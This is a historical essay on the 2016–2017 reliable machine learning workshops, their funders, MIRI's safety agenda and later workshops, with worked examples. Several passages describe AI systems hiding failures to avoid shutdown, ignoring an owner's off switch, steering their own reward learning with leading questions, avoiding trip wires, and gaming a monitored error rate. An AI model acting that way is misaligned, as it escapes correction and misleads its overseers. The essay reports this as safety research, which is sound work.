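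Amodei had helped to choose the recipients. According to Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, he sat on the review panel as its adviser and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy thinks, but is not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without his support.

The programme also paid for at least part of the workshop. Open Philanthropy judged the meeting beneficial for "field building", or drawing more researchers into the subject. That judgement was not independent, because Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. The institute says it "co-organized and sponsored" the meeting, which it calls an AI safety workshop. However, the call lists nobody from the institute as an organiser and does not use the word "safety". The funders evidently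 saw the event as part of their campaign, but researchers who answered the call may not have seen it that way.

Steinhardt had made the connection explicit in a June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which Younix translated into Chinese. Steinhardt wanted AI researchers to discuss the short-term and long-term risks of increasingly capable systems. The essay distinguishes "advanced AI", which does more complex and general tasks than were possible at the time, from "highly capable AI", which outperforms people in all or almost all domains. One section is titled "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research". Amodei and colleagues credit this essay and Christiano's online writings with inspiring parts of their paper.

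However, little of the technical material was new in 2015. Statisticians had studied reweighting since at least 2000, and Dawid and Skene's idea of learning accuracy from agreement was older. In a 1994 "call to arms" on safe AI, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had proposed formalising Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. The letter and the grants gave researchers a reason and the money to connect these lines of work.

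### MIRI's colloquium and its agenda

The Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which MIRI ran in Berkeley with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, ended the week before the workshop. Its first week covered transparency and its second covered robustness and error tolerance. The hosts shared the workshop organisers' concern about distribution shift. They also raised a concern missing from the workshop's call, that a system able to plan may have a reason to hide failures that would lead people to shut it down.

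Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped organise later editions of the workshop, spoke in the third week about designing a system that accepts being switched off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner stops it exactly when the action would be harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave the off switch alone. But if the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and an owner who pressed the switch by mistake 5% of the time would reduce the average to 9.5. The robot would then do better to ignore its owner. The example gives one answer to the call's question about an uncertain loss function, because the robot's uncertainty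 makes it safer.

Critch's talk, in the last week, was less related to the workshop's subjects. It was about programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. An earlier proposal was for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, which fails if the other program differs by a single character. Critch used a theorem about what bounded programs can prove to derive a less fragile rule.

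In the second week, Taylor presented MIRI's new agenda for machine learning. In the written version, Taylor et al. (2016) require that any solution still work for systems much more capable than those of the time. They reject methods that depend on a system not knowing some fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy. They also aim for guarantees that would be extreme in ordinary machine learning, such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. A classifier that errs once in 10,000 decisions and makes a million decisions a day errs 100 times a day. That error rate may be excellent for a spam filter, but it is too high if a single error could be irreversible.

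By this standard, some of the paper's suggestions are only temporary. One is to prevent a system from learning how its reward is calculated, which works only until the system finds out. Amodei and colleagues see the same weakness in trip wires, which a sufficiently capable system might recognise and avoid while doing harm elsewhere. They still recommend trying such methods, because a trip wire can at least show engineers that something has gone wrong in current systems.

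The two agendas nevertheless have much in common. Later in 2016, MIRI held a machine-learning workshop on goals that refer to the world instead of a system's sensor readings, measures of how much a system changes its surroundings, and ways to pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme. All three are responses to reward hacking or side effects. Two of the June organisers thus came from an institute working on the problems that their call had mostly left out. MIRI also welcomed the paper as "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

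### Reliability and long-term safety

At a government conference the following week, many supporters of reliability were far from sharing MIRI's concerns. The White House science office and Carnegie Mellon University held the conference on 27 and 28 June, and Amodei and Dietterich both spoke. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account, puts the audience at 70 to 100 people at any one time. Most talks were about checking present-day systems in cars, hospitals and other places where failure is dangerous. Attendees generally believed that long-term worries, such as whether people could keep control of AI, were not serious. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence, the audience was amused.

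Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a few accidents might frighten the public into stopping the research. Dietterich told the audience that the field had paid too little attention to safety. He suggested addressing unknown unknowns, the subject of the grant project, by using several models in parallel and searching creatively for flaws, which can find many problems but can't prove that none remain.

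The attendee was sympathetic to long-term concerns and spoke with only about a dozen people from outside the organisations devoted to those concerns, so the account is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed. But Conn had the same impression from watching all four of the White House events that summer. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control, transparency and bias that also seemed relevant to advanced AI.

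Amodei's position was between the two camps. At the conference, he described long-term dangers as "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it too early to work on them directly. On Conn's podcast, he called his disagreement with long-term safety researchers "tactical". Researchers learn fastest when they can predict a failure, test for it and try again, and in 2016 they could do this only with existing systems. This approach also won over sceptics such as Etzioni, who had publicly opposed worrying about long-term risk. He said of Amodei and his co-authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought earlier doubts had come largely from the subject's vagueness, since few researchers could see how to write a paper on it.

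The workshop benefited even more from this caution than the paper did. A statistician could contribute a bound on error under distribution shift without holding any view about superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers could attend for their own reasons. Results that worked would also be useful immediately, even if the long-term worries proved mistaken. A hospital, for example, would still want a classifier that can detect when a case is too unfamiliar for it to classify reliably.

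The drawback was that the call gave researchers little reason to study what makes the long-term problem distinctive. Better performance on unfamiliar inputs does nothing to correct a bad objective, and may help a system pursue it in more situations. A test for honest mistakes may also miss a system that conceals its mistakes. After reviewing the grants, Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some applicants would describe their existing work as safety research and carry on as before, which was easy to do under a heading as broad as reliability. It continued to support mainstream researchers nonetheless, and in 2017 recommended $1,337,600 over four years for safety research by Liang and three graduate students.

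Some of the people involved later treated the missing subjects as separate research areas. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). *Unsolved Problems* divides the field into four areas, keeping robustness and monitoring and adding alignment (steering what systems do) and external safety (hazards in how people deploy them). Critch moved further from the workshop's framing. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) start from the ways AI might threaten humanity's survival and ask what technical research could reduce those risks.

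Researchers still disagree about how to define AI safety. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the simplest definition is any research meant to reduce harm from AI, but this conflicts with two common ways of talking about the field. One defines it by catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. The June workshop easily fits the engineering definition, but it fits the catastrophic-risk definition only if its methods still work on much more capable systems.

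## The later workshops in Barcelona and Sydney

The workshop was held twice more under its original name, and its organisers broadened the questions it covered each time. It took place at NIPS (the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, now called NeurIPS) in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 and at ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017.

### The new calls

Steinhardt posted the Barcelona call on 13 September 2016, less than three months after the New York meeting. Liang and Weller stayed on as organisers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined them. Dietterich, Critch and Taylor were no longer organisers, which left the group with no members from MIRI. The sponsors still included organisations with long-term concerns: the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER),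 which studies threats to humanity's survival.

The first paragraph of the Barcelona call used the word "safety", which had not appeared in the June call. The organisers also asked how to deploy autonomous systems at a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible". In June they had asked only how people could do the monitoring.

For Sydney, ICML (2017) lists Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli as organisers. Milli was also at Berkeley. The subjects of the three calls compare as follows:

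| Subject | New York, June 2016 | Barcelona, December 2016 | Sydney, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Adaptation | Heading | Heading | Heading |
| Awareness | Questions under other headings | Heading | Heading |
| Monitoring | Heading | Heading | Questions only |
| Learning people's values | One question about an uncertain loss function | Heading | Questions only |
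| Reward hacking | Absent | Absent | Questions only |
| Human factors | Absent | Absent | Questions, and the setting for the three headings |

*Awareness* meant that a system should detect and signal when its predictions are no longer reliable. Some of this came from the June call, where the organisers had asked, under the heading of robustness, how a system could identify bad inputs and act cautiously. Awareness also included calibration. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

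A sensible rule for caution can fail when a system is miscalibrated. In the earlier example of a diagnostic system, a wrong answer had a loss of 100 and a referral to a doctor had a loss of 5. If the system is 97% confident and calibrated, answering has an expected loss of 3, so it should answer. Suppose the hospital then replaces its scanner, and the system is right only 80% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. The expected loss of answering rises to 20, but the system keeps answering because its reported confidence has not changed.

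The organisers also softened their example of a large change, from "zero distributional overlap" between training and test data to "low overlap". The new wording includes cases where engineers can still reweight the training data.

### Value learning

In *value learning*, a system learns what people want, so its designers do not have to write all of it down. The organisers asked how a system could learn to balance many considerations, how it should act while still unsure of them, and how to make it reflect its users' values.

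One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

The earlier example of the robot and the vase shows how this works. Carrying the box by the direct route earned 5 points and the detour earned 2, because the designer had given the vase no value. Suppose the robot now watches its owner carry a box and take the detour. It considers two explanations. Either the owner cares only about speed, or the owner also values the vase at 10 points, which would make the direct route worth −5. People do not always choose the best option, so a common model makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to the power of its value:

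P(detour, if only speed matters) = e² / (e² + e⁵) ≈ 0.05

P(detour, if the vase matters) = e² / (e² + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.999

If the robot initially assigned the two explanations equal probability, it should now assign about 95% probability to the vase mattering, without the designer having to mention vases.

But the owner may have taken the detour because the floor was wet. If the robot's model of its owner leaves out that explanation, the model is misspecified, and every further detour will make the robot more confident about the vase. Value learning can correct an objective that a designer wrote badly, but it can fail in the same kinds of ways that the June organisers wanted to prevent in other learning systems.

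A person who knows that the robot is learning can help it learn. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) describes a main-conference paper on this idea by Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. In their approach, people give instructive demonstrations, such as showing a robot how to make coffee instead of just letting it watch. An owner could point out the vase or walk around it on a dry floor.

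The new heading suggests that the organisers no longer wanted to take the loss function as given. Steinhardt had by then co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Hadfield-Menell was already working on the subject. But NeurIPS's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring, and mentions objectives just once, as something a system might have to adapt to. The organisers evidently wanted papers on value learning but left it out of the workshop's public description.

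### The Barcelona programme

CSER describes all 29 papers at the workshop as AI safety papers. It co-sponsored the workshop and wanted to "embed safety in the wider field", so it had reason to use the term broadly. Krakovna, who was looking for work relevant to long-term safety, picked out three of the papers, though her list was only a selection. The timetable from NIPS (2016) lists seven half-hour talks and five shorter ones, and most of their titles concern attacks, changing data or engineering.

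Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs altered to fool it. Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher, was another invited speaker. Octavian Suciu gave a contributed talk on exploitable bugs in machine learning. Such bugs matter because an attacker can crash the program that reads an image instead of having to fool the classifier.

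Yishay Mansour treated robust inference as a game between a predictor and an adversary, who may corrupt the observations using one of a finite set of rules. For example, if three accurate sensors each report whether a door is open and the adversary may reverse one of them, a majority vote is always right. With only two sensors, a reversal would make them disagree, and the predictor could not know which was correct. Mansour and his colleagues found efficient, near-optimal strategies for the predictor, both when the adversary must choose a rule in advance and when the adversary sees the input first. The guarantee holds only if the set includes every rule the adversary might use.

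Okke Schrijvers discussed prediction with selfish experts, an example of the strategic behaviour mentioned in the call. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance, and the system penalises the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3. If the system squares the difference, the expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast and still 0.3 for the exaggerated one. The choice of loss function therefore affects whether experts report what they believe.

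Anqi Liu's contributed talk, *Robust Covariate Shift Classification Using Multiple Feature Views* (2016), was about *covariate shift*, the name for a change in the mixture of inputs that leaves the right answers as they were. Instead of reweighting the training data by q(x)/p(x), a more cautious classifier uses the inverse ratio to reduce its confidence. If s(x) is its score in favour of "yes", it reports

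P(yes | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x) × p(x)/q(x)))

A score of 3 gives a probability of 95% for an input that is equally common in training and deployment, and 58% for one that is nine times as common in deployment. For an input that never occurred in training, p(x) is zero and the probability is 50%, whatever the score. That figure correctly reflects the lack of training data, but it is of little use to someone who needs a decision.

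Splitting the features into smaller groups, or views, can recover some information. Ten features with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, so almost every new input is a combination missing from the training data, though each of its ten values may appear there. The classifier can then learn from the separate views, provided that what it learned from one view still holds when the others change.

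Anca Dragan's invited talk, *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016), brought value learning into the programme. A learned objective can fit everything a person has done and still be wrong in a new situation. For example, a robot that has watched its owner only in rooms without vases cannot tell whether the owner cares about avoiding them, and more observations of the same kind would not help. By the time the robot first encounters a vase, it may be acting on its own. A robot that allows for both possibilities could take a detour around the vase or ask.

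Two of the papers on Krakovna's list addressed related problems. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied agents that learn a reward function while also trying to maximise reward, which may give them an incentive to influence what they learn. For example, an agent might earn 10 points if its owner wants an easy task and 4 if the owner wants a hard one. If it asks a neutral question, to which either answer is equally likely, it will earn 7 points on average, but it can secure 10 by asking a leading question that always produces the answer "easy". Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive. In the other paper, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell examined how rewarding a robot for compliance in the off-switch game can also have bad effects.

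The third paper, by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, was about systems that forget disasters. Some reinforcement learners train on a memory of recent experience. If the memory holds 10,000 steps and a skilled agent crashes once in 50,000, the memory will contain no crash about 80% of the time. The agent can then forget what leads to a crash, and crash again. Lipton and colleagues added a separate model that estimates how likely each state is to lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps, an approach they called "intrinsic fear". This gives the agent a lasting record of past catastrophes, but a person still has to define what counts as a catastrophe.

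Several other speakers dealt with systems already in use or close to it. Martin Zinkevich offered *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016), and Mykel Kochenderfer discussed how to build and validate a system that prevents aircraft collisions. D. Sculley of Google presented a scoring scheme for production systems. In a paper on the same subject, Breck, Cai and colleagues, including Sculley, list 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from experience with many such systems. They point out that engineers find it hard to write tests for a learned model because they cannot specify in advance exactly what it should predict. The day ended with a panel discussion, *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

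### Sydney and the case of Netflix

The final Sydney call, which Steinhardt and the other three organisers signed, added questions about people. The organisers asked what happens to a system's guarantees if its users make poor decisions or try to defeat it. They also adopted the term "reward hacking", which Amodei and colleagues had used the year before, and asked how to make an objective immune to it. They added cognitive science and game theory to the list of relevant fields and dropped causal inference.

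In the Sydney talk *Making Netflix Machine Learning Algorithms Reliable*, Jebara and Basilico (2017) described how Netflix, which had more than 100 million members in over 190 countries, used machine learning to rank films, arrange pages and choose the picture advertising each title. Netflix compared new models in A/B tests on real members, so even experimental models had to work reliably.

Netflix retrained its models automatically, typically every day. This helps a system adapt, but bad data on any day can produce a bad model. The company therefore checked each new model against fixed limits and earlier runs. For example, if the number of training examples suddenly fell, the system raised an alarm and did not publish the model. Once a model was in use, other checks tested for impossible outputs, such as probabilities that did not add up to 1, and for models or data that were too old. Engineers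 also compared predictions with what members did.

Some models learned continuously. In *Thompson sampling*, a system picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, acts on it, and uses the result to update the probabilities. If picture A has an 80% probability of attracting more viewers than picture B, the system shows B about 20% of the time. Jebara and Basilico recommended keeping some of this exploration permanently, because a system that stops showing B may never detect that tastes have changed.

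When something failed, the service fell back in stages. Members normally saw a picture chosen for them. If that choice was unavailable, the system used one chosen without personal data, and if that was missing too, a default picture. Netflix also caused failures deliberately. A program called Chaos Monkey shut down servers at random to make sure the service could keep running without them, and Jebara and Basilico applied the same idea to training data. Their model might have to handle a type of home page row that had not existed during training, so they added a category called "unknown" and assigned a small fraction of the training examples to it so that the model would learn some response.

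This gives a model a reasonable default, but no knowledge of the new type of row. Suppose members choose something from 10% of the existing rows, but from only 2% of rows of the new type. If engineers pick the "unknown" examples at random, the model will predict about 10% for the new type until it has data on it. For Netflix this is a small mistake. A surgical assistant could use the same checks on its inputs, but it has no equivalent of a default picture.

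Netflix's stated goal was to maximise members' satisfaction and retention. The checks help engineers find out whether a model is working as intended, but none would reveal a conflict between satisfaction and retention, such as a member who keeps watching without enjoying it. Netflix would need an answer to the organisers' questions about values to identify such a conflict.

### What followed

Value learning, which had been a part of reliability in Barcelona, became the main subject of *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop at NIPS in December 2017. Three of the five Barcelona organisers, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud, ran it with David Krueger and Dragan. Reliability, including robustness to distribution shift and adversarial data, was one of its three central challenges.

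*Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), is linked to the earlier workshops mainly by its wording. Its question about adaptation repeats the Barcelona and Sydney versions almost word for word, including the three examples of large changes, and its question about monitoring is also very similar. Hadfield-Menell and Goodfellow both gave talks, and the workshop site lists Steinhardt and Milli, apparently as reviewers. The organisers divided the field into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). Specification, which included reward hacking, side effects and fairness, now had equal standing with robustness.

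About 100 people attended the Safe ML workshop at ICLR, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). One aim was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety, but only 5 of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety, while 14 were about adversarial examples. Goodfellow urged researchers to look beyond small changes to an input, the attacks for which guarantees are easiest to state. Like Amodei and colleagues, the panellists connected reward hacking with adversarial examples, but they warned that solutions to near-term problems might not work for long-term ones.

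A paper by Krueger and colleagues shows how closely the problems can be related. They imagine a household robot that predicts whether its owner will want coffee. Suppose the owner wants coffee on half of ordinary mornings, so the robot's best guess is wrong 50% of the time. If the owner always wants coffee after being woken early, the robot can reduce its error to zero by waking the owner early every day. In the notation used earlier, the robot lowers L_q(f) by changing q, the distribution of mornings, without improving f's predictions. An operator who monitored only the error rate would see an improvement.

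Liang's group at Stanford worked on measuring the effects of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets in which the shifts came from real applications, such as identifying tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new conditions than on familiar ones. Four years after the first workshop, existing methods designed for distribution shift, its central problem, still did not close the gap. In 2022 the group extended the benchmark to adaptation without labels, in work cited by *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). This is closer to the situation of a hospital that has plenty of new images but no diagnoses for them.

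Other researchers have since run workshops on the same subject. Ilyas, Kalavasis and colleagues held *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* at NeurIPS in 2025, on learning from missing, corrupted or strategically manipulated data. It added the jailbreaking of chatbots to the familiar problems. In April 2026, Hosseini, Aoki and colleagues held *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* at ICLR, on monitoring models as their data change. None of these organisers had run the 2016 or 2017 workshops, and the shared subject does not show that they were continuing them.

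The 2026 workshop received 126 submissions, according to ICLR. Two of its themes, detecting a change and responding to it, correspond closely to awareness and adaptation. The third was how to do both at large scale, where data arrive from many sources and every check costs money. The organisers also asked for ways to limit false alarms and to adapt a model without losing what it had learned.
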